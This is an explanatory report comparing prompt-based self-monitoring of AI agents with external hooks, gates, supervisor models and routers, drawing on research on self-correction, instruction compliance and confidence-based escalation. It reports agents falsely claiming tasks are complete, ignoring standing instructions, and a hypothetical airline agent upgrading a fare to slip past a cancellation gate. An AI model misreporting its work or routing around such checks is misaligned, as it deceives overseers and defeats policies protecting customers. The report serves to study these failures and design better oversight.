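# Architecture-level metacognition for AI agents: hooks, external monitors and tool-call inspection compared with prompts

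## What it means for an AI agent to monitor itself

An AI agent is a language model, a program trained to continue text, that runs in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Companies use agents to repair software, search the web and serve customers. Agents also make mistakes that a careful person would catch, such as repeating a step that has already failed or breaking a rule in their own instructions.

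Developers have two broad ways to deal with this. They can use prompt-level self-regulation, which means instructing the agent in its prompt to monitor and correct its own work, and leaving it to the model whether and how to do so. Or they can use architecture-level monitoring, which means building checks into the software around the model so that they run whether or not the model initiates them.

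If checks outside the model work better, the reason is not obvious. Moving a check outside the model usually adds other things, such as extra computation, a stronger model as adviser, or hand-written rules. Any of these could explain an improvement by itself.

### The loop and the software around it

Suppose a customer asks an airline's customer service agent to cancel a basic economy ticket bought three days ago, and the airline's policy forbids cancelling such tickets more than 24 hours after booking. The run starts when ordinary software, called the harness, sends the model a prompt containing the policy, a list of available tools and the customer's message. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, a structured request to run something, in this case a reservation lookup. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the text. The model reads everything so far and writes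 its next step. If that step is a request to cancel, the harness carries it out too, unless something stops it. The ordered record of messages, reasoning, calls and results is called the trajectory.

Commercial agents work this way. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a run in which a user asks a coding agent to fix failing tests. On the first turn, the model requests a test run and gets back three failures. On the second it reads two files, on the third it edits one and reruns the tests, and on the fourth it writes that the bug is fixed. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same cycle for a rival product and adds that each pass is exactly one call to the model, which receives the full history every time.

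The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness. The model only produces text, while the harness builds the prompts, processes the answers, runs the tools and keeps track of state. A tool call is therefore only a proposal until the harness acts on it, which allows an outside check to be applied before the tool runs. Anthropic lets developers approve some tools in advance, block others, and cap the number of turns or the money spent. When the harness refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of the result, and typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed.

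By default, though, the loop ends when the model writes a message with no tool call, and the harness does not assess whether the work is finished. Even the simplest agent therefore makes one important self-assessment, which is whether it is done. That assessment can be wrong. Van Duijn and colleagues cite experiments by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported tasks as complete while the state of the system showed otherwise. People check such things out of habit, but the textbook argues that somebody has to design the check into an agent.

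### Monitoring and control

Psychologists use the term metacognition for monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. The term comes from work in the 1970s, especially a 1979 paper by John Flavell, who distinguished metacognitive knowledge from metacognitive experiences. For example, a student has metacognitive knowledge if she knows she is bad at remembering dates, and she has a metacognitive experience when she feels during an exam that an answer is on the tip of her tongue.

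*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) splits thinking into an object level, which does the work, such as memorising a list, and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level. The meta level monitors the object level by receiving information from it, and controls it by sending back information that starts, continues or ends an action. The modelling goes only one way, since the object level has no model of the meta level.

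The most important point for agents is that monitoring and control can occur without each other. Control needs a separate monitoring component because, like speaking into a telephone handset, it yields no information about the other end. Monitoring can also exist without control. Nelson and Narens call this case "spylike" and give the example of a time traveller who may not affect history. An airline agent that writes in its reasoning that a fare looks non-cancellable, and then cancels it, is in much the same position. Control without monitoring is just as easy to build. For example, a harness can end every run after twenty turns, whatever state the work is in.

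Humans are not a reliable benchmark for self-monitoring. In an experiment by Nelson and Leonesio, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, but they later recalled 49 percent. Each item got only one study trial, and Nelson and Narens call for more work on the role of motivation, so the students may have overestimated their mastery (bad monitoring) or stopped despite knowing better (bad control). The recall score does not show which happened. An agent that declares success too early may likewise have either problem. Bad monitoring requires a better signal, and bad control requires a more binding response to the signal.

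Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, write the chain out for AI systems and add two links, evaluation and adaptation:

$$u \xrightarrow{M,V} z \xrightarrow{\pi} a \xrightarrow{A} h_{t+1}$$

Here $u$ is some intermediate product of the system, such as a reasoning trace or a retrieved document. Monitoring $M$ and evaluation $V$ turn it into a signal $z$, a control policy $\pi$ maps the signal to an action $a$, and adaptation $A$ incorporates the consequences into the system's next state $h_{t+1}$. Any of these steps can fail. In the airline case, $u$ could be the reservation record and the proposed cancellation, $z$ the finding that the 24 hours have passed, $a$ a refusal, and $h_{t+1}$ a conversation that now contains the refusal and its reason.

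Their position paper reports no experiments, but it offers a useful test. Monitoring counts as metacognitive only when its result is available for later evaluation or control, so a confidence score that is only written to a log does not qualify. The definition is purely functional. Neither it nor the word "metacognition" in the rest of this report implies that the system is aware of anything.

### What researchers mean by the word, and what they have found

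Much of the AI literature uses "metacognition" loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no clear shared definition in their survey of the field, *Metacognition in LLMs*. Researchers often use the word when a model simply reflects on an answer and revises it. Others mean a model's confidence, its ability to tell whether it knows something, or its ability to change strategy when a task changes. Ji and colleagues find the label applied to prompting styles, retrieval planning, tool-use control and agent memory. For each finding, Van Duijn and colleagues therefore ask what exactly the system monitors, how anyone knows, and whether the result then controls anything.

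There is some evidence that models can monitor themselves, but it is mixed. One measure borrowed from psychology is the M-ratio, $\text{meta-}d'/d'$. The denominator measures how well the model does the task, and the numerator measures how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence captures all the information in the task evidence. Liu and colleagues compare two studies. In one, models stated their own confidence, and the ratios were roughly 0.62 to 0.92. In the other, researchers computed confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its output, and the ratios were roughly 0.85 to 1.05. The studies used different models and tasks, so the gap is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that an outside observer can extract more information from a model than the model reports.

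Language models seem to be worse at control, which means acting on their self-assessments, than at monitoring. Liu and colleagues report that leading models predict their own success better than chance, but that these predictions generally do not lead to reliable changes of strategy. In one study of tool use, decisions did improve, but the judgement came from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal signals. Van Duijn and colleagues call the evidence on control "even thinner" than that on monitoring, and Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are "not yet capable of robust metacognition". The survey by Liu and colleagues also lists agent frameworks in which added metacognitive parts raised task success. Such frameworks tend to add model calls as well, so the higher score alone doesn't show what the monitoring contributed.

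The missing control could come from outside the model. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that metacognition may arise in a system as a whole rather than within a single model. Liu and colleagues report an objection from some researchers that purely external mechanisms are fixed human designs and therefore make self-improving agents rigid. This objection has some force for an agent that should learn new skills over months, but much less for a refund rule, which is meant to be rigid.

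Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, try to make the missing layer measurable. They propose to score an agent system $s$ on a task $u$ with a profile of five numbers between 0 and 1:

$$D(s,u) = (C, T, M, A, Mc)$$

$C$ is context sensitivity, or whether behaviour changes when, and only when, relevant context changes. $T$ is temporal continuity, or keeping a consistent picture over a long run. $M$ is multimodal coordination, which for agents mostly means combining tools, and $A$ is adaptive interaction, or revising a strategy after feedback. These four measure how well an agent uses its control flow, memory, tools and planning. The fifth, $Mc$, is metacognitive monitoring, and most current frameworks lack the layer above the loop to which it belongs. To test it, an evaluator would vary the difficulty of tasks, include some unsolvable ones and ask the agent to predict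 its success, then check whether its confidence matches its results and whether it spends more effort where it expects more trouble.

The need for a fifth score rests partly on MIRROR, a benchmark that tested sixteen models from eight laboratories. Its results show that models may have signals about their own reliability and still fail to use them when choosing actions. Upreti and colleagues identify this as the monitoring-without-control case. They propose an architectural remedy in which a monitor observes the trajectory and a controller intervenes when the monitor signals a problem.

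They have not yet run their own benchmark, and their published profiles are illustrative estimates. The scores depend on observable behaviour, whatever the system's internal design, so a model that detects its own mistake could earn the same $Mc$ as one whose harness catches the mistake. That may be fine for a buyer of agents, but it hides whether a gain comes from self-regulation or outside monitoring.

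### Three questions to ask of any check

We can see that difference by asking what triggers the check, who or what judges the result, and who has authority over the action that follows. Classifying a whole design as "inside" or "outside" the model is too coarse, because one of these can be outside the model while another is inside.

The table applies the questions to five common designs. A reflection prompt is an instruction to the model to review its own work. A supervisor model is a separate language-model call that reads the agent's work and advises or corrects the agent; the table shows the advisory kind. A hook is code that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point in the loop. A gate is a check that can refuse a proposed action before it takes effect. A router is code that sends a task or step to one of several handlers. Routing to a person, a tool or another model is called escalation.

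| Design | What triggers the check | Who or what judges | Who has authority | The airline agent, about to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection prompt | The model, if it follows the instruction | The model | The model | It may check the fare rule first, skip the check, or misread the rule |
| Supervisor's advice | The harness, on a schedule or after a warning sign | A second model | The agent's model | The second model writes that the fare is non-cancellable; the agent may cancel anyway |
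| Hook | The harness, at a fixed point | Whatever the attached code consults | Depends on the code | Before any cancellation, code adds the fare rule to the conversation, or blocks the call |
| Gate | The harness, before the action takes effect | Usually a written rule | The harness | Code compares the booking time with the rule and refuses the call |
| Router | The harness, when a request or step arrives | A rule or threshold, sometimes on the model's own confidence | The harness | The request goes to a human clerk, and the agent never makes the decision |

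The hook row is vague because a hook determines only when its code runs. That code may do very different things, such as write a log entry, add a reminder or stop the call. A gate is often a hook whose code can stop the call.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, uses gates to check calls that would alter the database. Before such a call runs, the gate compares it with a policy rule written as code, then either allows it or rejects it with a reason. The gate consults no other model and reads only records that the agent could also read, so a stronger model or privileged information cannot explain any benefit. In tests, airline agents do break policies stated in their prompts. A gate enforcing the same policy differs from a prompt in three ways: the check always runs, code judges the call, and the agent cannot override a rejection. A higher success rate would not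 by itself show which of these differences caused it.

Bad judgement also does more harm when a monitor has the authority to block actions. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a method for compiling written airline and retail policies into gates. Some candidate rules refer to an argument that the tool does not accept, and such a rule would block the tool permanently. The compiler removes these faults before the gate goes into use. If a supervisor that could only advise had an equally bad rule, it would give bad advice, which the agent might ignore.

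Many real designs mix internal and external monitoring. A harness can detect that the agent has sent the same failing request three times and insert a message suggesting another approach. Detection then happens entirely outside the model, but the model still decides what to do and may continue as before. If the agent can instead call a supervisor whenever it is unsure, the judgment is made outside the model, but only when the model calls for it. A router that hands over every request on which the model reports low confidence places both the trigger and the authority outside the model, but it is no more reliable than the model's own report.

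Even with a gate, much still depends on the model, because the gate controls a single call and not the plan behind it. If the airline agent reads that a basic economy ticket can't be cancelled, it might upgrade the customer to a fare that allows cancellation and then cancel the ticket. A gate that checks only the fare at the time of cancellation would allow this.

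## Self-monitoring by prompt, and how far agents follow it

Prompt-level self-regulation adds almost no overhead and needs no change to the harness. It works only if the model follows the instruction, judges its own work correctly and acts on that judgement. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, on different tasks and models.

### How the main methods work

Metacognitive prompting relies on the prompt alone. In *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhao (2023) gave a model a question and five instructions in a single input. In their example, the model must decide whether "What are the most beautiful beaches in the world?" and "What is the most beautiful beach?" are paraphrases. It has to clarify its understanding of both questions, make a preliminary judgement, assess that judgement critically, confirm a final decision with reasons,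 and rate its confidence from 0 to 100 percent. In the sample response, the model notes that one question concerns several beaches and the other only one, decides that the difference is minor, calls the questions paraphrases and reports 95 percent confidence.

The model writes all of this as one continuous text, and no software checks whether it really reconsidered. The confidence rating comes last and no later step uses it, so it is not metacognitive monitoring in Ji and colleagues' sense.

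Wang and Zhao tested the method on four models and ten language-understanding datasets. Average scores were 4.8 to 6.4 percent higher, in relative terms, than when the prompt only told the model to think step by step. With worked examples in the prompt, the method also beat a majority vote over ten sampled answers by 2.2 to 3.5 percent, so extra computation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, they reported the best result from several iterations, and their strongest model was the original GPT-4.

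*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) works on whole attempts at a task. An agent makes an attempt and an evaluator scores the trajectory. If the attempt failed, a separate model call receives the trajectory, the score and any earlier lessons, and writes a short lesson on what went wrong and what to do differently. The harness stores the lesson, resets the environment and starts a new attempt with the stored lessons, usually three at most, in the prompt.

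Although the method is known for self-reflection, the agent does not choose when to reflect. In AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks such as finding a spatula in a drawer, one version used a hand-written rule that called for reflection when the agent had repeated an action and received the same response more than three times, or had taken more than 30 actions. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, the evaluator compared the agent's answer with the correct one. The agent decides only whether to follow the lesson on its next attempt.

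With the hand-written rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. The comparison agent had the same rule and restarts but wrote no lessons, and it stopped improving after six or seven rounds, so the written lessons probably contributed. The HotPotQA result is harder to apply. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) objected that Reflexion's gains there depended on knowing whether each answer was correct, which a deployed agent usually does not know.

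A more recent scheme has the model assess the problem before solving it. In *Before you ‹think›, monitor*, Oh (2025) turned Flavell's 1979 account of metacognition into a sequence of prompts for mathematics problems. In the first, the model must analyse the problem without solving it and return a few keywords and a difficulty rating between 0 and 1. In the second, it receives these and a list of strategies, such as "percentage calculations" or "linear equations", and picks one. It solves the problem in the third, and in the last it scores the solution from 0 to 1 on whether the steps connect, the approach is reasonable, the calculations are right and the question has been answered.

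Ordinary code then acts on the numbers. For a difficulty rating $d$, it sets

$$\text{token budget} = 400 + 400d, \qquad \text{temperature} = 0.3 + 0.2d$$

where tokens are the fragments of text that a model produces, and temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing them. A problem rated 0.5 therefore gets 600 tokens and a temperature of 0.4. If the four scores average at least 0.85, the code stops. Otherwise it starts another cycle, up to a maximum of three, and tells the model that low scores suggest a harder problem than it first thought. The model makes every judgement in this scheme, but the code decides when to ask for one and what follows from it.

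Oh tested the scheme with one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 659 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model solved 75.4 percent of them with the scheme, 68.4 percent with Self-Refine, in which the model repeatedly criticises and revises its answer, and 67.1 percent with Self-Verification, in which the model checks candidate answers by working backwards. The new scheme took 28 to 38 percent more time. The other methods had 800 tokens per solution, the most that Oh's formula allows, so longer solutions do not explain the gain. The gain might come from the list of strategies, which GPT-4, a much stronger model, produced. Oh did not test the list without the difficulty rating, so the benefit of monitoring remains unclear.

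### Whether a second look improves the answer

These methods all depend on a model's ability to judge its own work, which Huang and colleagues found to be poor in 2023. When GPT-4 reviewed its GSM8K answers without outside feedback, its accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two. They also argued that any gain from self-correction should be compared with other ways of using the same amount of computation. In their test, a debate among copies of a model reached 83.0 percent using nine responses, while a majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2.

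Newer models do better, but how much depends on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that revisited their answers without tools or feedback. The largest gains came on SAT problems, which require finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6 to 93.6 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97 to 100. On multiple-choice questions from a difficult reasoning benchmark, Haiku fell from 35.0 to 34.5 percent and Gemini 3 Pro made a statistically insignificant gain of about one point. Revision turned at most 2.1 percent of all SAT answers from right to wrong, but up to 13 percent on the other question sets. In the word game Codenames, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns and scored worse, which looks more like a habit of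 changing answers than a judgement about them. The study did not compare revision with a majority vote that used the same amount of computation, so some of the gains may come from extra computation.

Whether a second look pays also depends on how good the first one was. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separated two effects that a single accuracy score hides. One is recovery, when revision makes a wrong answer right, and the other is disruption, when it makes a right answer wrong. If $p$ is the share of answers that are right at first, $r$ the share of wrong answers that recover and $q$ the share of right answers that revision disrupts, then accuracy changes by

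$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,q$$

Zhang's data for one reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, show how much $p$ matters. On a test of causal inference, the model's initial accuracy was 64 percent. Revision recovered 26.5 percent of its errors and disrupted 3.4 percent of its correct answers, which raised accuracy by 7.3 points. On GSM8K, where initial accuracy was 92.5 percent, the two rates were similar, at about 27 and 2.5 percent. But the model started with only 99 errors and 1,220 correct answers, and it had four fewer correct answers after revision. About half of its first attempts at GSM8K hit a length limit, so these figures may not hold for unrestricted reasoning. Even so, it follows arithmetically that a more accurate agent needs a lower disruption rate for the same review step to be worthwhile.

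Zhang tested 29 open-weight models and found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on causal inference. Zhang also tried five revision prompts with eleven models on the reading questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it least, while prompts that pushed the model to switch its answer added more disruptions (right answers made wrong) than recoveries (wrong answers made right).

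Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often review their work without being told to, but this seems to change few answers. *First Try Matters* (2025), a study of eight such models, reports that usually under 2 percent of their reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Part of the problem may be that models can check their work but do not start to. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often correct an error in someone else's text but miss the same error in their own. The measured blind spot was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, where zero would mean equal success on both. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average of 64.5 percent for fourteen open models, and says that appending "Wait" to the model's output cut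 this by 89.3 percent. Because the word carries no information about the error, its effect suggests that an outside mechanism could improve an agent just by making the check happen, even with the same model as judge.

Outside information also helps. In an experiment in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models learned only whether their first answer was right or wrong, and all scored 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with self-reflection. Much of the gain came from keeping correct answers, which the models did at least 97 percent of the time. When told an answer was wrong, only DeepSeek-R1 and Claude found the right one clearly more often than a random new choice would have.

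Some models also fail to act on good feedback. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a system that gave models a tool to check whether the web links they cited were real. GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links that it had flagged, and 48 invented links survived up to 14 rounds of correction. In its final responses, 7.5 percent of links were dead. With the same tool, the figure for the stronger GPT-5.1 was 0.6 percent, so the difference came from how the models used the results.

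### How reliably agents follow standing instructions

A self-monitoring instruction helps only if the agent follows it. The best evidence on how far agents follow instructions comes from coding agents. Developers often add a file of standing instructions, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, to a software project, and the harness loads it at the start of every session.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared 621 versions of such files with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents made in 268 projects. They used a language model to extract explicit, actionable instructions that left visible traces in the files. Another model wrote a small script to test for each instruction. They could check 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant commit.

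On average, agents complied with an instruction 59.8 percent of the time. They followed 54.4 percent of the instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3 percent in none, and the remaining 8.3 percent in only some. Mean compliance was 66.0 percent for GitHub's Copilot, 52.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Code and 51.2 percent for OpenAI's Codex, although these agents worked on different projects under different instructions.

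The sharp split is partly a result of having few commits per instruction. The median instruction had only three relevant commits, and about a quarter had just one, which can only give a score of 0 or 100 percent. Even when Voria and colleagues kept only instructions with at least five commits, 86 percent were still at one extreme. The scripts are a bigger worry, because only 71 percent of the 94 checked manually tested the instruction faithfully. Some required the exact file name that the instructions had given as an example, so they would mark an instruction as never followed even when the agent had obeyed it. Others passed a commit whenever they found no violation, which raises the compliance figures.

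A controlled experiment avoids most of these problems. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the end of the instruction file for 86 programming tasks. The rule required the agent to put the comment "# @tracked" under the first line of every Python function it added or changed. The researchers wrote the rule in four ways and ran each version three times per task. A session counted as compliant only if every affected function had the comment.

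| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | gpt-oss-120b in qwen-code | Qwen3-Coder-Next in qwen-code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order ("Add the comment...") | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Order with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| Condition ("If you add or modify...") | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Prohibition ("Never add or modify... without") | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

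The rule is trivial to carry out, yet the strongest model broke it in more than a fifth of sessions even under the best wording. Sonnet 5's compliance fell from 72 percent to 17 percent when the same requirement was worded as a prohibition. The two open-weight models did far worse: Qwen3-Coder-Next almost never complied, and gpt-oss-120b complied in about a fifth of sessions at best, when the rule came with a reason. Both ran only in qwen-code, a different harness, so either the models or the harness could be responsible for the low rates. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence per style, so some differences may come from the particular sentence rather than the style.

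In all three combinations where wording made a significant difference, agents followed the conditional version less often than the direct order or the order with a reason. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that the agent must first judge whether the condition applies, and may overlook it. Self-monitoring instructions are often conditional too, as in "if you are unsure, stop and ask", and it is presumably harder for an agent to notice that it is unsure than that it has edited a function.

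Neither study tested self-monitoring instructions directly. Voria and colleagues had to exclude instructions that leave no trace in the files, such as an order to run a code checker. An order to reconsider a plan leaves no trace there either, so a developer who relies on one has trouble telling whether the agent obeys it.

### Stated confidence and the decision to act

An agent can also report its confidence as instructed and then act without regard to it. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) gave twelve models questions that nobody can reliably answer in advance, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. Each model, acting as an analyst's assistant, could give the client a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted declining as the correct choice.

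The models answered 6.5 percent of the time when given only the question, 14.8 percent with two past prices, and 54.0 percent with a full panel of market indicators. The average distance of their stated probabilities from 50 percent rose only from 4.7 points to 7.7.

A separate experiment tested whether the panel's content mattered. Models answered 24.5 percent of the time with a short panel and 37.6 percent with a full one. When Aggarwal replaced every number on the full panel with a false but plausible one, they still answered 36.8 percent of the time. The full panel seems to have made models more likely to answer, whether or not its numbers were true. Three Claude models accounted for most of the effect, while four models never answered and three nearly always did.

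The 48-point figure should be read with care, because it counts a model that answered "52 percent" as having committed itself. If only probabilities at least 15 points from even odds count, the rate with the full panel drops from 54.0 to 7.5 percent. A client who read the probability would often have seen that the model was very unsure. But an agent that places a trade has to turn the probability into a decision, and the decision no longer shows that uncertainty.

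So a prompt that only asks for a confidence figure is a weak safeguard, because a developer monitoring the stated probabilities would have noticed little change while the decisions changed a great deal. Aggarwal got a much better result by adding a paragraph that told the models to classify the question as knowable or unknowable before acting. With the full panel, this cut the share of questions they answered from 54.0 to 10.2 percent. The models called 90 percent of the questions unknowable and answered fewer than 1 percent of those. A paragraph of the same length that told them to be thorough and diligent cut the share answered only to 47.6 percent.

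This is good evidence that prompt-level self-regulation can work when the required judgement bears directly on the choice at hand, though the developer has to know in advance which judgement to ask for. An outside rule also improved on the models' own decisions in a test of six open-weight models on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Aggarwal applied a cut-off to each model's own estimate of its predictive advantage. The best cut-off classified 83.7 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 67.9 percent for the models' own decisions to answer or decline.

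### The case for keeping regulation inside the agent

Although models are unreliable at regulating themselves, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that agents that improve themselves over time should do their own checks. They say such an agent needs to assess its own abilities, plan what and how to learn, and evaluate whether its way of learning works. Today, people mostly do these jobs by designing fixed training loops.

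Liu and van der Schaar expect fixed loops to fail when the domain changes or the agent's ability grows. A loop that trains an agent on its own correct solutions suits mathematics, where answers are easy to mark, but may not suit fine motor skills. They compare an improving agent to an athlete, who gains from simple corrections at first and later needs subtler ones. Their most concrete evidence is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and chooses for itself which skill to learn next. It did better than versions that followed a curriculum designed by experts. However, Voyager's method of learning was still fixed, and Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that their hypothesis still needs systematic study.

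Their argument is about learning across many tasks, whereas most of the checks in this report act within a single run. They make a similar distinction when they class Reflexion as improving performance on particular tasks rather than regulating how an agent learns.

A refund rule is meant to stay fixed, but some other outside checks become outdated as agents improve. Reflexion's limit of 30 actions was a reasonable sign of trouble for a 2023 model on a task such as finding a spatula. The same limit would interrupt an agent that can carry out long plans, even when its work was going well. The argument is therefore stronger against monitors that guess from an agent's behaviour whether it is in difficulty than against gates that enforce a fixed policy.

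It also depends on agents being able to judge themselves. Liu and van der Schaar cite research in which fixed self-improvement loops lost their effect as models became better at producing solutions than at evaluating them. They treat this as a weakness of fixed loops, but an agent in charge of its own learning would face the same problem if it could not tell good work from bad. They prefer shared control to full autonomy, partly because an unsupervised agent could get stuck in unproductive learning or drift away from what people want. Under shared control, people might set the goals and limits and the agent would manage its learning within them, perhaps gaining more freedom as it proves reliable.

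## Routing by an outside rule: the same self-knowledge advised and enforced

Aggarwal's cut-off test showed that a fixed rule could use a model's estimate of its own abilities better than the model did. The MIRROR benchmark, published in April 2026, makes the comparison in smaller steps. It uses each model's record of strengths and weaknesses in three ways: showing it to the model, showing it with an instruction to act on it, and giving it to a router that decides in the model's place.

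### From a score to a rule

The researchers first measured each model's accuracy when it simply answered questions from a bank covering eight domains: arithmetic, logical, spatial, temporal, linguistic, social, factual and procedural reasoning. They split each model's domains at its median accuracy and classed the lower half as weak, so every model has weak domains, however capable it is.

The main experiment used sixteen models and 597 tasks, each with two components from different domains. For each component, the model could answer by itself, use a tool or defer to someone else. Of the tasks, 297 were the same for every model, and the other 300 each paired a domain where a particular model was strong with one where it was weak.

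The main measure is the confident failure rate, which counts how often a model went ahead in a weak domain and got the answer wrong:

$$\text{CFR} = \frac{\text{weak-domain components where the model proceeded and was wrong}}{\text{all weak-domain components}}$$

| Use of the domain scores | Who decides whether to hand over | Mean confident failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model | 0.600 |
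| Shown to the model | The model | 0.605 |
| Shown with an instruction to act on them | The model | 0.514 |
| Enforced by a router | The router | 0.143 |

Showing models their scores made no difference (an effect size of −0.04 standard deviations). Adding the instruction lowered the failure rate by 9 points (0.84), and the router lowered it by another 37 points (1.21). From the first condition to the last, the rate fell by 76 percent.

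MIRROR concludes that "only architectural constraint is effective". Its third condition contradicts this, because the effect of 0.84 is large by the usual conventions and statistically significant ($p = 0.0004$). In the experiment, self-knowledge alone changed nothing, an instruction to use it helped somewhat, and taking the decision away from the model lowered the measured failures most.

This is another case of monitoring without control, often called the gap between knowing and doing, and it is easy to overstate. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark for long-running decisions, points out that comparison with a better-informed rule does not separate bad monitoring from bad control. In MIRROR, the router had measured scores that the model lacked in the first condition, so the 76 percent reflects both better information and enforcement. The second condition is a fairer baseline because the model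 had the same scores as the router. Using it changes the result only slightly, since the rates in the first two conditions are nearly equal.

### What the confident failure rate leaves out

A larger problem is that a component the model hands over cannot count as a confident failure, regardless of the outcome. A router that handed over every weak-domain component would score exactly zero, as one did in MIRROR's retrospective simulation. Some of the fall from 0.514 to 0.143 therefore follows from how confident failure is defined.

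*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing agents on pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. In one version the agent should act, and in the other it should refuse or ask, for instance because two records conflict. A pair counts only if the agent gets both versions right, so an agent that always hands over scores zero. The best of 17 frontier models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50 percent.

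MIRROR has no such pairs, but it reports enough to calculate a fairer measure. The model would have failed 61.3 percent of the tasks that the router escalated, and the other 38.7 percent were unnecessary escalations. The router thus prevented about 1.6 failures for each unnecessary escalation.

System success is an even better measure because it counts every component that ends up right, whoever answered it. The table gives averages for eleven of the models. The last column is calculated from the two before it and assumes that the resolver (the person or tool that takes over an escalated task) is right 50.2 percent of the time. That was the measured accuracy of the people and tools that handled 540 escalated components.

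| Use of the domain scores | Handed over | Answered correctly by the model | System success with a resolver right 50.2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 32.4% | 37.5% |
| Shown to the model | 15.3% | 31.0% | 38.7% |
| Shown with an instruction | 23.5% | 28.8% | 40.6% |
| Enforced by a router | 54.3% | 21.0% | 48.3% |

The paper's own calculation gives nearly the same result, a rise from 0.373 to 0.475. With a realistic resolver, a 76 percent fall in confident failures therefore corresponds to a gain of about ten percentage points in tasks done correctly. The gain is still substantial, and about three of those points came from the instruction.

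The table also suggests that the router did better mostly because it handed over much more work, and that it was hardly better than the instructed models at choosing what to hand over. With the instruction, models handed over 13.3 points more of the work than with no information, and their own correct answers fell by 3.6 points, so they would have got about 27 percent of that extra work right. The router handed over a further 30.8 points, and the models' own correct answers fell by another 7.8 points, which is 25 percent of the further work handed over. These percentages are rough because they come from net changes in averages. An instruction strong enough to make the models hand over half their work might have achieved a similar gain, although the compliance figures for coding agents give reason to doubt that models would follow it consistently.

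### Who takes over

Handing over more work helps only if the resolver does it better. MIRROR's creators calculated system success with the router for several levels of resolver accuracy $q$, and their results lie almost exactly on a line:

$$S(q) \approx 0.226 + 0.497\,q$$

The first term is the work the model keeps and gets right. The second is the half it hands over, multiplied by the resolver's accuracy, $q$. With $q = 0.8$, success is 0.623, and with a perfect resolver it is 0.723. Success equals the no-router figure of 0.373 at $q \approx 0.30$, so a less accurate resolver would make the system worse than the model alone. The count of unnecessary escalations implies a higher break-even point, nearer 39 percent, because it comes from a different part of the data. By either estimate, a resolver that was right half the time was above break-even only because the models did so badly in their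 weak domains. If escalation also takes time or money, the break-even point is higher.

Sending an agent's least confident answers to a larger model can lower accuracy. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), the released model got 92.7 percent of test items right by itself, and the larger Gemma 4 31B got 87.5 percent. Sending Gemma the half of the items on which the released model was least confident lowered the combined accuracy to 87.7 percent. A perfect choice of items would have reached 95.7 percent, so Gemma did get some items right that the released model missed, but the confidence score did not identify them. *EpiArb* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that low confidence is a poor reason to defer when the expert is strong only in some areas. A router therefore also needs information about which items the resolver is likely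 to get right.

In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested setups in which the resolver is another copy of the same model. They asked four models for facts such as the publication years of books or the growth rates of countries. In one setup, a single agent searched the web itself. In two others, an orchestrating agent without web access could pass each question to a fresh copy of the model with web access. The orchestrator could choose whether to delegate in one of these setups and had to delegate in the other.

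On facts from after the models' training, forced delegation averaged 66 percent and optional delegation 64 percent, both below the single agent's 75 percent. GPT-5's scores dropped the most. On recent growth rates, it scored 89 percent as a single agent, 43 percent with optional delegation and 35 percent with forced delegation.

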